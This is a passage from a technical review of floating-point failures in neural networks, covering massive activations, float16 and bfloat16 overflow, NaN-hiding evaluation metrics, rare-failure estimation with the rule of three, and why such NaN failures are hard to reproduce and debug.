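Very large values in transformers are usually concentrated in a few places. By a common definition, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, a value is a *massive activation* if it is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. Of the 24 models in Chen and colleagues' main analysis, 20 had at least one. Qwen2.5-1.5B had none, even though one of its values reached 7,968, because the other values for that token were also large. Float16 overflow depends only on a value's absolute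 size, so a model can be at risk without having any massive activations.

The best-known explanation for extreme activations is based on attention. The softmax weights in an attention head (one of the attention operations that a layer runs in parallel) must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is useful. In that case, trained models often put almost all the weight on the first token or another token with little content, known as an attention sink. This requires the sink's score to be much larger than the others, and extreme values in the residual stream produce that difference.

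In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed part of this during training. As attention concentrated on fewer tokens, the largest score entering softmax grew from 4 to 10. That is far below the FP16 limit of 65,504, so something else must amplify the values before they overflow.

One possible cause of overflow is SwiGLU, a common layer that multiplies two transformed copies of its input. If the two sets of weights point in the same direction, doubling the input roughly quadruples the output. Dong and colleagues found that these weights grew steadily more aligned during training. They also found that the large values moved between positions early in training and later settled in a few fixed ones, which they call hot channels.

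Normalisation is probably part of the reason training doesn't correct this. Each layer works on a normalised copy of the residual stream, so what it computes depends only on the relative sizes of the values. The stream can therefore grow without making the model's predictions worse, as long as the number format can represent its values. In 22 of the 24 models, the highest peak was in the residual stream.

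The cause of massive activations isn't settled. Chen and colleagues make no causal claim, and they cite recent work suggesting that massive activations and attention sinks occur together but are distinct. It seems clear that the model uses these values, because removing them or rounding them crudely does disproportionate damage.

### DINO engines that ignored the image

Vision models can have the same problem. In *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, Nishikawa (2026) used a small Nvidia computer to test networks for identifying birds of prey near wind turbines. Two were based on Meta's image models DINOv2 and DINOv3. In DINOv2, activations were at most 87 in blocks 18 to 20 but reached 356,409 in the last three blocks and the classifier. In DINOv3, they reached 155,118.

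Nishikawa compiled the whole DINOv2 network for the device as a float16 engine. The engine returned identical logits for 1,881 of the 1,882 test images, and its accuracy was 12%, worse than guessing among the six species. A failure like the silent RMSNorm one above could explain this. If the last normalisation returns only zeros, the logits are just the classifier's bias terms, which are the same for every image.

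The broken engine took 8.0 milliseconds per image and the correct float32 engine took 16.0, so a developer who looked only at speed would have chosen the broken one. Nishikawa recommends three cheap checks:

- Confirm that the output changes when the input does.
- Record the largest activation inside each part of the network, because the values at the boundaries between parts may look normal.
- Compare file sizes. A part in float32 is about twice as large as the same part in float16, which shows what the compiler actually built.

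These checks would miss a milder problem in the same study. In float16, a smaller vision transformer's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 88.0% on images 224 pixels wide, averaged over 30 training runs, though its output still depended on the image. On images of 64 pixels or less, it lost almost no accuracy, so a test on small images would have missed the drop. Rebuilding it in float32 restored the accuracy but took 2.5 times as long.

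### An autoencoder with a safety flag

Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, works on compressed versions of images called latents and uses an autoencoder to convert between latents and pixels. The autoencoder can overflow in float16, so its configuration includes a flag, force_upcast, that makes the standard generation program run the autoencoder in float32.

The flag protects only programs that read it. In *Forging Tree-Ring*, Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026) switched the generator to float16 to fit it on free T4 graphics processors, which don't support bfloat16. The standard program still generated images correctly, but the code that converted images back into latents called the autoencoder directly and produced NaNs.

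Tamim and colleagues fixed this with a small function that switches the autoencoder to float32 before each direct call and back afterwards. On a test image, the repaired program gave exactly the same final result as one with the autoencoder in float32 throughout. The failure came from a code path that did not check the setting marking the autoencoder as needing float32, rather than from a mistake in the arithmetic.

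### Weather models with room to spare

Many models' activations stay far below the overflow limit. Siegert ran five AI weather models in float16 from 52 starting dates, keeping the physical data in float32, and recorded the largest value that any component returned.

| Model | Largest value | Times below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1,733 | 38 |
| FourCastNet | 559 | 117 |
| FastNet | 225 | 291 |
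| SFNO | 208 | 315 |
| Pangu-Weather | 120 | 544 |

No component returned an infinity or a NaN. This doesn't quite rule out an overflow hidden inside a component, as Siegert argues it does, because an infinite denominator can produce zeros. But the float16 forecasts were almost as accurate as the float32 ones, so any hidden overflow can't have affected accuracy much.

The five models forecast step by step, using each output as the next input. In four of them, the largest values stayed constant over the ten days. FourCastNet's rose from 116 to 559 after day 6, probably because its forecasts had drifted outside the range of its training data. That is still far below the overflow limit, but a test of only the first few days would have missed the rise, and ten days may not be enough to find the peak of a longer forecast.

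The same models can fail completely if converted carelessly. When Siegert converted all of Aurora to float16, including the physical data, the first forecast step contained no finite values.

### Failures on every input and on rare ones

The DINO and Aurora failures affect essentially every input. Aurora's sea-level pressure values, for example, overflow regardless of the weather. The Stable Diffusion XL failure also occurs in ordinary use, but only on one code path.

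Gemma 3 27B probably belongs in this group too. Its peak activation is more than ten times the limit, and massive activations often occur on the first token, which every text has. The next section describes a scoring run with a Gemma 3 model that returned only NaNs. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2026 bug report about its successor, Gemma 4, in which the image-processing part overflowed in float16 and the model produced only padding tokens. A single test in the right format would reveal failures like these.

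Rare overflows are more likely in a model whose usual peak activation is just below the limit. Qwen3-32B would overflow on an input that raised its peak by a factor of 1.9, and gpt-oss-20b would overflow at a factor of 1.5. Nobody has shown that such inputs exist. Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B in float16 on 4,500 questions and got the same answer as in float32 for 95.5% of them, so overflow can't be common on these questions. The model could still behave differently on much longer texts.

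### Range against precision

Bfloat16 avoids nearly all these overflows, but it makes silent errors more common. Zhu and colleagues measured how often five language models changed their answers to medical, legal and financial questions when run in a smaller format than float32. The models always chose the most likely token, so any change came from rounding.

| Format | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
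| bfloat16 | 8.0% to 16.5% |
| float16 | 3.8% to 6.0% |
| float32 on other processors | 0.01% or less |

The formats had no systematic effect on accuracy, and a changed answer may still be correct. But a hospital that asks the same question on two machines would expect the same answer.

Most of the error comes from storing results rather than from the arithmetic. A matrix multiplication sums its products in float32, then rounds the total to 16 bits for the next kernel. These rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer. If the accumulated error exceeds the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens, the model outputs a different token, and the rest of the answer may change too. To test this explanation, the researchers ran everything in float32 and truncated only the results passed between kernels. The more digits they kept, the fewer answers changed.

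Unlike an overflow, this kind of error mainly affects inputs where two tokens are nearly tied, but in some models bfloat16 damages ordinary inputs too. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Pythia-70M, a small language model, has logits with a median of 1,061, while the top two typically differ by only 0.73. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the output of softmax, so the large median is harmless in float32. But between 1,024 and 2,048, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 8 apart, so the top logits often round to the same value. The model's loss rose from 4.55 to 6.68, so the typical probability it gave the correct token fell from about 1 in 95 to 1 in 800.

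The weather models were also more accurate in float16 than in bfloat16. Float16 changed their average global error by at most 1.4%, whereas over the first five days bfloat16 raised several of Aurora's errors by 5% to 25% and FourCastNet's by 8% to 66%. The two formats ran at the same speed. Float16 is therefore the better 16-bit format for a model whose activations stay well within its range, as Qi and colleagues also found for reinforcement learning.

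Zhu and colleagues go further and describe float16 overflow as very infrequent, because values in their tests always stayed below 1,024. This seems to conflict with the survey, which found peaks of 17,664 and 35,328 in two of the same models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The results probably differ because Zhu and colleagues looked at the inputs to matrix multiplications, which normalisation has already shrunk, while the survey also covered the residual stream. They also tested no Gemma models. Their finding shouldn't be applied to a program that stores the residual stream of an untested model in float16.

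### Overflow in 8 and 4 bits

Smaller formats have a much narrower range, and some cannot represent infinity. The result of an overflow therefore depends on the format and on how the software converts values to it.

| Format | Largest value | Result of an overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit float with 5 exponent bits (E5M2) | 57,344 | ∞, or 57,344 if the conversion saturates |
| 8-bit float with 4 exponent bits (E4M3) | 448 | NaN, or 448 if the conversion saturates |
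| 4-bit float (E2M1) | 6 | 6 |
| 8-bit integer | 127 | 127 in the usual saturating conversion |

A conversion that saturates replaces an overflowing value with the largest value the format can hold. This lets the computation continue but makes the error silent. Without saturation, an overflow in E4M3 becomes NaN because the format has no infinity. Integers and 4-bit floats can't represent NaN, so a NaN converted to one of these formats becomes an ordinary number unless the accompanying scale factor becomes NaN.

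Before storing activations in these formats, programs usually divide each group of values by a shared scale, chosen so that the largest value fits. This prevents overflow but can round small values to zero. In Qwen3-32B, the activations peak at 35,328. If they all share one scale, adjacent 8-bit integers represent values 278 apart, and anything below 139 in magnitude rounds to zero. The median value for the token with that peak is 12.4, so at least half of that token's values become zero.

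Chen and colleagues measured this loss in eight models. When they set the scale by the largest value, the rounding error was about 0.1% of the signal's energy in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has a low peak, and 4% to 10% in most models with higher peaks. They also tried cutting off the top 0.1% of values, which gives the rest finer steps. This raised the error to more than 90% of the signal's energy in most of the models with higher peaks, because the massive activations held nearly all of that energy.

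Large weights can do similar damage. Siegert simulated 8-bit integer weights in FastNet and found that one error measure more than doubled. Nearly all the increase came from one layer, where one of the 86 inputs had weights about 75 times larger than a typical input's. Those weights set the scale, so about a third of the layer's weights rounded to zero. Integer weights have one advantage. As *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of deliberately induced errors, points out, even a corrupted weight can't exceed the limit set by its scale.

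Newer formats use a separate scale for each small block of values, so a large value reduces precision only within its own block. Dong and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters in one such 4-bit format, NVFP4, and its loss was 0.94% higher than in bfloat16. Correcting the errors in the hot channels and keeping the most sensitive operations in higher precision reduced the gap to 0.58%.

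### Remedies and their costs

**Upcasting** means running some or all of a network in a larger number format. Upcasting a whole language model makes it much slower, because graphics processors have special circuits for 16-bit matrix multiplication. On Nvidia's H100, Qwen3-14B took 42 milliseconds per token in bfloat16 and 547 in float32.

Upcasting only the parts that need it takes much less time. Zhu and colleagues kept the residual stream in float32 and did the matrix multiplications in float16, which took 48 milliseconds and reduced changed answers to between 1.2% and 2.4%. Most of the survey's peaks occur in the residual stream, so this should also prevent many overflows. Their full method, HEAL, splits each activation into a float16 number and a float16 remainder and multiplies both by the weights. It also stores the values used in attention as 16-bit integers with a scale. HEAL reduced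 changed answers to 0.1% or less but took 92 milliseconds.

The time saved depends on where the large values are. Nishikawa divided DINOv2 into five parts and needed float32 only for the last one, which cut the time from 16.0 to 8.7 milliseconds on images 32 pixels wide. DINOv3 needed float32 in all four of its parts, so dividing it cut the time by only 6%.

**Rescaling** shrinks activations before they overflow and enlarges the weights that multiply them to compensate. For example, if an activation of 100,000 is multiplied by a weight of 0.01, dividing the activation by 16 and multiplying the weight by 16 gives 6,250 and 0.16, and the product is still 1,000. The division has to be built into the preceding layer's weights, because an activation that has already become infinite can't be recovered. Zhu and colleagues recommend rescaling the 0.1% to 1% of channels where extreme values typically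 occur, and say it adds no runtime overhead. But someone has to identify those channels first, and will miss any that become large only on rare inputs.

A developer could also divide the whole residual stream by 16. RMSNorm gives almost the same result for x and x/16, and Gemma 3 27B's peak would fall to 43,520, which fits in float16. Dividing by a power of two loses no precision unless small values underflow. The normalisation would still have to square its inputs in float32.

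**Clamping**, also called clipping, can keep activations within the range of the number format. *Orion* (2026), a system for training language models on Apple's Neural Engine, clamps activations to ±65,504, the float16 limits, before softmax and layer normalisation. Overflow was one of three bugs that had made every training run of an earlier system produce NaNs after a single step. Clamping takes little compute and doesn't change activations already within the float16 range.

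Clamping is also the remedy most likely to hide an error. If two attention scores should be 100,000 and 70,000, softmax should give the first all the weight. After clamping, both are 65,504, so each gets half. Clamping Gemma 3 27B's peak of 696,320 would also distort the token's other values if that peak dominates the root mean square. The next RMSNorm would divide by a number 10.6 times too small, so the other values would come out 10.6 times too large.

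## Why do validation sets miss the triggering inputs?

A validation set can reveal a failure only if it contains an input that triggers the failure. If a network fails on 1 input in 100,000, a test on 10,000 inputs will miss the failure about nine times out of ten. A larger test set helps only if it contains the right kinds of input, the evaluation program detects NaNs, and the model runs the same way in testing as in deployment.

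### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of its inputs. The chance that n independent test inputs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for judging reports of zero complications, and states it for samples of more than 30.

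| Test inputs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day at a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A developer needs about 3 million test inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once (last row).

The figure of 300 failures a day is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in further calculations to be conservative can backfire. It discusses a Bayesian alternative, which starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the result. The choice of prior matters a lot when the test finds no failures. A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an average estimate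 of 1/(n + 2) after n clean tests, or about 100 failures a day after 10,000. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 50.

A better prior would use what the developer knows about the network. Pangu-Weather's activations stayed far below the float16 limit, while Qwen3-32B's reached about half of it. An overflow is clearly less likely in Pangu-Weather, even though testing each network on 10,000 inputs without a failure would give the same 3/n upper bound on the failure rate.

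### Inputs that test data leave out

The rule assumes that the test inputs are independent, and many aren't. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Of these pairs, 300 test the form of a name used to address someone, and all 300 use the same eight sentence frames. If a numerical failure depended on the frame, the 300 pairs would amount to only eight tests.

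The rule also assumes that inputs in deployment resemble the test data, which is less likely to hold for numerical failures than for most other failures. Many numerical failures occur at extremes, such as a constant image, a fully masked sequence or an unusually large activation. People who build test sets have good reasons to leave such inputs out. A benchmark question needs a correct answer, which a photograph taken with the lens cap on doesn't have. Very long texts take a lot of compute, so evaluation programs often cut them short. An empty text field, which can become a sequence of nothing but padding, looks like a mistake in the data, so people delete it.

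Suppose 1 in 20,000 frames from a camera is blank, and the network returns NaN for every blank frame. At a million frames a day, that is 50 failures a day. A curated test set with no blank frames will never reveal the problem, even if it contains 3 million images. A random sample of 10,000 real frames has a 61% chance of containing no blank frames, so it would probably miss the problem too. Deliberately testing one blank frame would reveal it.

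Similarly, no image in the standard MNIST data set of handwritten digits triggered a NaN in a trained network, but TensorFuzz, a tool that mutates inputs at random, found an input that did.

Data from real users are more representative than a benchmark. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that a small beta test can partly correct for differences between evaluation and deployment, but not for changes over time. For example, a new group of customers may later upload longer documents than anyone did during the beta test.

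### Metrics that hide a NaN

Even when a validation input does trigger a NaN, the final score may not show it. A classifier's evaluation program usually picks the class with the largest score and compares it with the label. In Python, the standard tool for picking the class is NumPy's argmax function, which returns the position of the largest value. An example in NumPy's documentation applies argmax to a list that begins with a NaN, and it returns the NaN's position. The NumPy developer ptvirtan (2010) introduced this behaviour in *r8509* so that NaNs would propagate, as they already did in NumPy's max function, which returns the NaN itself. But the position that argmax returns is an ordinary integer, so the program can still compare it with the label. If all the scores are NaN, the predicted class is always the first one.

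If one of the scores is NaN, argmax and a hand-written loop that replaces its best score whenever it finds a larger one can pick different classes, and neither reports a problem. For the scores 2, NaN and 5, argmax picks the second class. The loop picks the third because NaN > 2 is false, so it skips the NaN.

The table shows how common calculations treat an input whose scores are all NaN.

| Calculation | Result | Effect on the evaluation |
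|---|---|---|
| Position of the largest score | first class | an ordinary right or wrong answer |
| "Is the correct answer's score higher?" | false | an ordinary wrong answer |
| Plain average of the losses | NaN | the whole average becomes NaN |
| Average that skips NaNs | average of the other losses | the input disappears |
| Random choice of the next token in PyTorch | error | the program stops |

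With 10,000 test inputs, one NaN in the first two rows changes the accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is too small to prompt an investigation.

A plain average makes the failure obvious because a single NaN turns the whole average into NaN, but people find this inconvenient. In *`nan` training loss but eval loss does improve over time*, Hugging Face forum user jjdv described a model whose evaluation results kept improving while the displayed training loss was NaN. A reply explained that the display showed the average of all losses so far, so one bad value had made every later average NaN. Hugging Face's training program now filters these values by default. According to Hugging Face's *[Trainer] Add nan/inf logging filter*, the program leaves NaN and infinite losses out of the log and uses the average of the current logging window, typically 500 steps. The filter changes only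 the log, so a NaN can still damage the weights. A developer who wants both a readable average and a warning needs to count the non-finite values separately.

The last row of the table means that the same model can fail silently in validation but raise an error in deployment. In another forum thread, *Nan in tensors and evaluation for GPT2 finetuning (clm)*, a fine-tuned model stopped with an error about NaN or infinity when its developer generated text with it. An evaluation that always chose the most likely token could have run to the end.

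### Scores of 0% and 100%

Babarytskyi and colleagues ran their evaluation on Nvidia T4 processors, which don't support bfloat16, the format in which Google trained Gemma 3. They first ran three 12-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 12B and two Ukrainian versions of it, in float16. The activations overflowed, and all 1,444 log probabilities for each model were NaN, with no error message.

Babarytskyi and colleagues counted a pair as correct if the log probability of the correct sentence was greater than that of the incorrect one. NaN is never greater than NaN, so a program that applied this rule would have recorded 1,444 wrong answers. They noticed the NaNs and switched to float32. The three models then scored 80.1%, 88.9% and 88.6%, which were three of the four best results in the study.

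An overall score of 0% would have looked suspicious, since guessing gives 50%. But on the 300 pairs about forms of address, the models that worked correctly averaged far below 50%, and one scored only 1.3%, so a score of 0% caused by NaNs could have been mistaken for a real result there.

NaNs can also produce a perfect score. Another Hugging Face user, pengaaa (2025), ran Microsoft's small language model BitNet b1.58 2B4T in float16 on several standard benchmarks and reported the results in *Run inference with lm-evaluation-harness generated strange accuracy results*.

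| Benchmark | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (four options) | 25.04% | 25% |
| PIQA (two options) | 49.51% | 50% |
| WinoGrande (two options) | 49.57% | 50% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0% | about 0% |
| TruthfulQA, single correct answer | 100% | well below 50% |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | NaN | not applicable |

Nobody replied to the post, so the cause is unconfirmed, but NaN scores would explain the whole pattern. If every score is NaN, argmax picks the first option each time. On HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, this gives accuracy no better than guessing. In the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, the evaluation software lists the correct answer first, so always picking the first option gives 100%. The other version divides one sum of probabilities by another, so its result is also NaN.

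Another clue is that HellaSwag and PIQA each have a second accuracy figure, adjusted for answer length, and it was identical to the first. The two figures usually differ in a working model, but they would match if every score were NaN.

### Testing one configuration and deploying another

Running 10,000 inputs in bfloat16 without a failure provides almost no evidence about overflow in float16, so none of those runs count as tests when the rule of three is applied to float16. The same applies whenever validation and deployment differ in a way that affects the arithmetic.

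**Number format and chip.** A company may validate a model in bfloat16 on a data-centre processor, then deploy it on a phone or an older graphics card that uses float16. The deployed program may also contain different weights from the ones the developer tested. *Orion* describes an earlier training system for Apple's Neural Engine that compiled its programs before loading the saved weights, so the chip kept computing with old ones.

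**Batch size.** Many evaluation programs process texts one at a time, so they need no padding. A server that handles several requests together pads the shorter texts to the length of the longest. In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so if the padding comes first, a padding token can attend only to padding. Because padding is masked, that token's entire row of attention scores is masked, and an ordinary softmax returns NaN. A text that triggers this failure in a batch can run without error when evaluated alone.

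Libraries often add numbers in a different order on different chips or for different batch sizes. In float16, adding 40,000, 30,000 and −20,000 from left to right overflows at the first step. Adding −20,000 before 30,000 avoids the overflow and gives 50,000. Matrix multiplications usually avoid this problem by summing in float32, but other sums may not.

Validating the compiled program on the deployment hardware, with realistic batches, finds failures that affect every input and often takes only a few minutes. It can still miss rare failures because, as with the validation set, passing on n inputs only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

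### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Researchers have developed methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs that ordinary sampling would miss. Their main concern was harmful behaviour by language models, but some of the methods could also apply to numerical failures.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define the problem as estimating how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property on inputs drawn from a precisely specified distribution. Containing a NaN would be one such property, although they studied whether a particular token got the largest logit. They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. To find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. Each estimation method could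 run the model only 65,536 times.

The more accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the rare event is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a failure affects 1 query in a million and occurs only in very long texts, which make up 1 query in 1,000. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen long texts should produce about 10 failures. That gives a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for long texts, and multiplying by their share of the traffic gives 1 in a million. A tester who sampled randomly from all traffic would need 3 million queries to be fairly sure of seeing even one failure.

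In this example the developer already suspects long texts. Wu and Hilton's methods instead use gradients to find which tokens raise the target logit. A NaN gives no useful gradient, so a version for overflow would probably have to look for tokens that raise the largest activation.

Importance sampling still has to find at least one triggering input, so Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need one. It splits each recorded set of final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

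*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested another approach, multilevel splitting, on the same three models. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For overflow, a program could estimate how often the largest activation exceeds 20,000, then how often it exceeds 30,000 among the cases above 20,000, and so on up to 65,504. Six such steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, would give a final probability of 1 in a million.

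Parulekar and Liu's method generates artificial activations from a fitted distribution, and some of its worst underestimates occurred because that distribution had the wrong tails. This would be a serious weakness in predicting overflow, which depends entirely on the tails. An artificial activation may also overflow even though no real input could produce it.

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst case among many queries from a much smaller test. For each test query, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are, then extend the line to rarer queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value in 86% of tests on dangerous chemical and biological information.

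This extrapolation works because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so even a query that has never produced a harmful answer has some probability of doing so. A numerical failure, by contrast, usually happens either every time a given input is run or never. Developers could instead extrapolate the largest activation, a continuous measure of how close an input comes to overflowing. They would have to measure it in float32 or bfloat16, where it stays finite.

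Some later inputs should produce larger values than any seen in validation. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) notes that the next input may have a larger prediction error than any in the test set. The same is true of activations. If a million more texts came from the same distribution as the 5,000 in the survey by Chen and colleagues, about 200 of them should exceed the highest peak activation among the first 5,000, ignoring ties.

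How far they exceed it depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose 1 text in 100 has a peak above 20,000 and 1 in 1,000 has a peak above 25,000. Two simple curves fit these measurements exactly:

- If each tenfold drop in frequency adds 5,000 to the peak, about 1 text in 130 billion overflows. At a million queries a day, that is one failure in roughly 350 years.
- If each tenfold drop multiplies the peak by 1.25, about 1 text in 21 million overflows, or one every three weeks.

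A developer would need many more measurements to tell these curves apart. Extrapolation also can't predict failures that come without warning. For example, a developer can't use the brightness variation in thousands of normal photographs to estimate how often someone leaves the lens cap on.

More recent methods focus on the text a model generates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) modifies a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the change. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and devote more of the sampling to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. A version for overflow could favour answers whose activations are already close to the limit.

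Nobody seems to have applied any of these methods to numerical failures. The closest work, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), gives conditions that rule out overflow for all inputs within a certain distance of a given input, but doesn't estimate how often overflow occurs in use.

Jones and colleagues also suggest running their forecasts continuously on a deployed model, which would make the forecasts less sensitive to differences between test data and real queries. For overflow, this would mean recording the largest activation for each query and raising an alarm when these values approach the overflow limit.

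## Why are these failures hard to debug?

A NaN gives a developer very little information about its cause. It has usually passed through many other operations by the time it reaches the output or the loss, and the failure may not recur the next time the program runs.

### NaNs far from their cause

During training, a NaN can show up one step after the error that caused it. For example, suppose a batch normalisation layer takes a square root whose derivative is infinite at zero variance. If the variance is zero at step 1,001, the NaN may not show up until step 1,002.

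| Step | Loss | Gradients | Weights after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.31 | finite | finite |
| 1,001 | 2.30 | some NaN | some NaN |
| 1,002 | NaN | NaN | NaN |

Suppose the backward pass at step 1,001 produces a NaN gradient. The forward pass was correct, so the loss for that step looks normal. The program then updates the weights with the NaN gradient, and the loss becomes NaN at step 1,002. A developer who inspects the batch from step 1,002 will find nothing wrong with it. Reproducing the failure requires the batch from step 1,001 and a copy of the weights from before that step.

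At first, the NaN affects only the layers before the faulty one, because gradients flow backwards. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, can spread it to the rest. Clipping computes the length of the whole gradient and shrinks every entry if the length exceeds a limit. One NaN entry makes the length NaN, and PyTorch's clipping function then multiplies every entry by NaN. If several processors train the model together, they average their gradients at each step, so a NaN on one processor reaches all the others.

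Reloading old weights may not be enough to get rid of a NaN. Adam, a popular training algorithm, also keeps running averages of past gradients. If a NaN has entered these averages and the developer restores only the weights, the NaN comes back at the next step.

The automatic check in float16 training would have caught this failure, because it skips any update whose gradients aren't finite. Training in bfloat16 usually runs without that check, since gradients rarely underflow in a format with such a wide range.

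A NaN loss also has many possible causes, and some popular fixes treat only the symptom. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a program from Stack Overflow whose loss grew until it became NaN. Other users advised lowering the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.0005. Training then worked, but the real cause was that the developer hadn't normalised the inputs, so the same failure could return with new data.

### Operations that swallow a NaN

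Some operations turn a NaN back into an ordinary number. Whether ReLU does this depends on how the programmer wrote it, because every ordered comparison with a NaN is false.

| Way of computing ReLU | Result for NaN |
|---|---|
| If x > 0, return x; otherwise return 0 | 0 |
| If x < 0, return 0; otherwise return x | NaN |
| fmaxf(x, 0) in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language | 0 |
| PyTorch's relu function | NaN |

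All four give the same result for every ordinary number, so a normal test can't distinguish them. PyTorch also has two functions that return the larger of two values. If one value is NaN, maximum returns NaN, while fmax returns the other value. A developer who rewrites a PyTorch model in CUDA can therefore make its NaNs disappear without fixing their cause.

Suppose the normalisation in the three-layer network at the start were followed by a ReLU that returns 0 for NaN. The input (400, 300) would then make u and v zero, so all three logits would be zero. The network would give each class a probability of one third, and nothing in its output would show that a calculation had failed.

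A NaN can also disappear when it changes which part of a program runs. Laguna (2023) gives the example of a program that computes x = a/b, then takes one branch if x is below a threshold and another if it isn't. If x is NaN, the program takes the second branch, which may produce ordinary numbers.

On most ordinary processors, the invalid-operation flag would still record that a NaN had occurred. Laguna points out that Nvidia's graphics processors have no such flag and send no signal. The NaN therefore leaves no trace unless the program checks the value before it disappears.

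### Failures that do not repeat

Yan and colleagues ran each of the 63 programs in their benchmark ten times on its own data. Only 37 of the 79 numerical bugs appeared in all ten runs. Their search tool, GRIST, exposed 76 of the 79 every time. The researchers also found many GitHub issues and forum posts in which developers complained that they couldn't reproduce NaNs their users had reported.

Much of the variation between training runs comes from random numbers, which training programs use to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and choose which activations to drop. A fixed seed makes the random number generator produce the same sequence each time, but reproducing a failure that appears after three days of training still takes another three days.

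A fixed seed also doesn't guarantee the same arithmetic. Nvidia's processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes a product and a sum and rounds only once, at the end. Nvidia warns in its guide to floating-point arithmetic that such implementation choices affect the accuracy of a result. They can also decide whether a NaN appears. Suppose a float32 program computes √(x² − y²) and both x and y are 1.6:

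- If the program rounds both squares before subtracting, they are equal and the result is √0 = 0.
- If the compiler uses a fused multiply-add, the program rounds y² up slightly but keeps x² exact. The difference is about −0.0000001, and its square root is NaN.

The compiler may choose either version, and the choice can change when a programmer edits a nearby line.

In a deployed language model, the arithmetic can depend on other people's requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes multiplying the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and getting exactly the same result each time. Even when every kernel in a model's forward pass is repeatable in this way, users can still get different answers to the same prompt, because the batch size varies with the server's load and the order of addition can vary with the batch size. A request that failed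 on a busy server may therefore work when a developer sends it alone.

Switching off an optimisation to simplify the problem can also change the result. When a language model generates text, it normally stores the attention keys and values for earlier tokens in a KV cache. Without the cache, it recomputes them for every new token. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) found that they always produced different text in float16. The study tested three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, generating up to 128 tokens per answer. In float32, both methods produced the same text.

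Chodavarapu and Xu explain that the two methods add numbers in a different order. The cached version was more accurate in 8 of 9 comparisons, though rounding differences might be expected to help each version about equally often. They take this as a sign of a systematic effect, but their generation program may also have contributed. Either way, a developer can't assume that a failure will still occur when the cache is off.

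### The dispute over CVE-2026-7141

vLLM is a popular open-source program for running language models on servers. It stores the KV cache in fixed-size blocks of memory. When a request ends, its blocks return to a shared pool with the old numbers still in them.

In April 2026, the user Zyz3366 reported in *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource* (2026) that these old numbers were affecting later requests. The same prompt gave completely different outputs even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Zyz3366 also warned that one user's conversation could appear in another user's answer. The bug was listed as CVE-2026-7141 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

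One explanation is that NaNs left in recycled KV cache blocks can reach the answer. A request rarely fills its last block completely, so the unused positions still hold old values. Attention gives these positions a weight of zero, but zero times NaN is still NaN. AjAnubolu (2026), in *[Bugfix] Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttention models*, proposed filling recycled blocks with zeros to prevent this.

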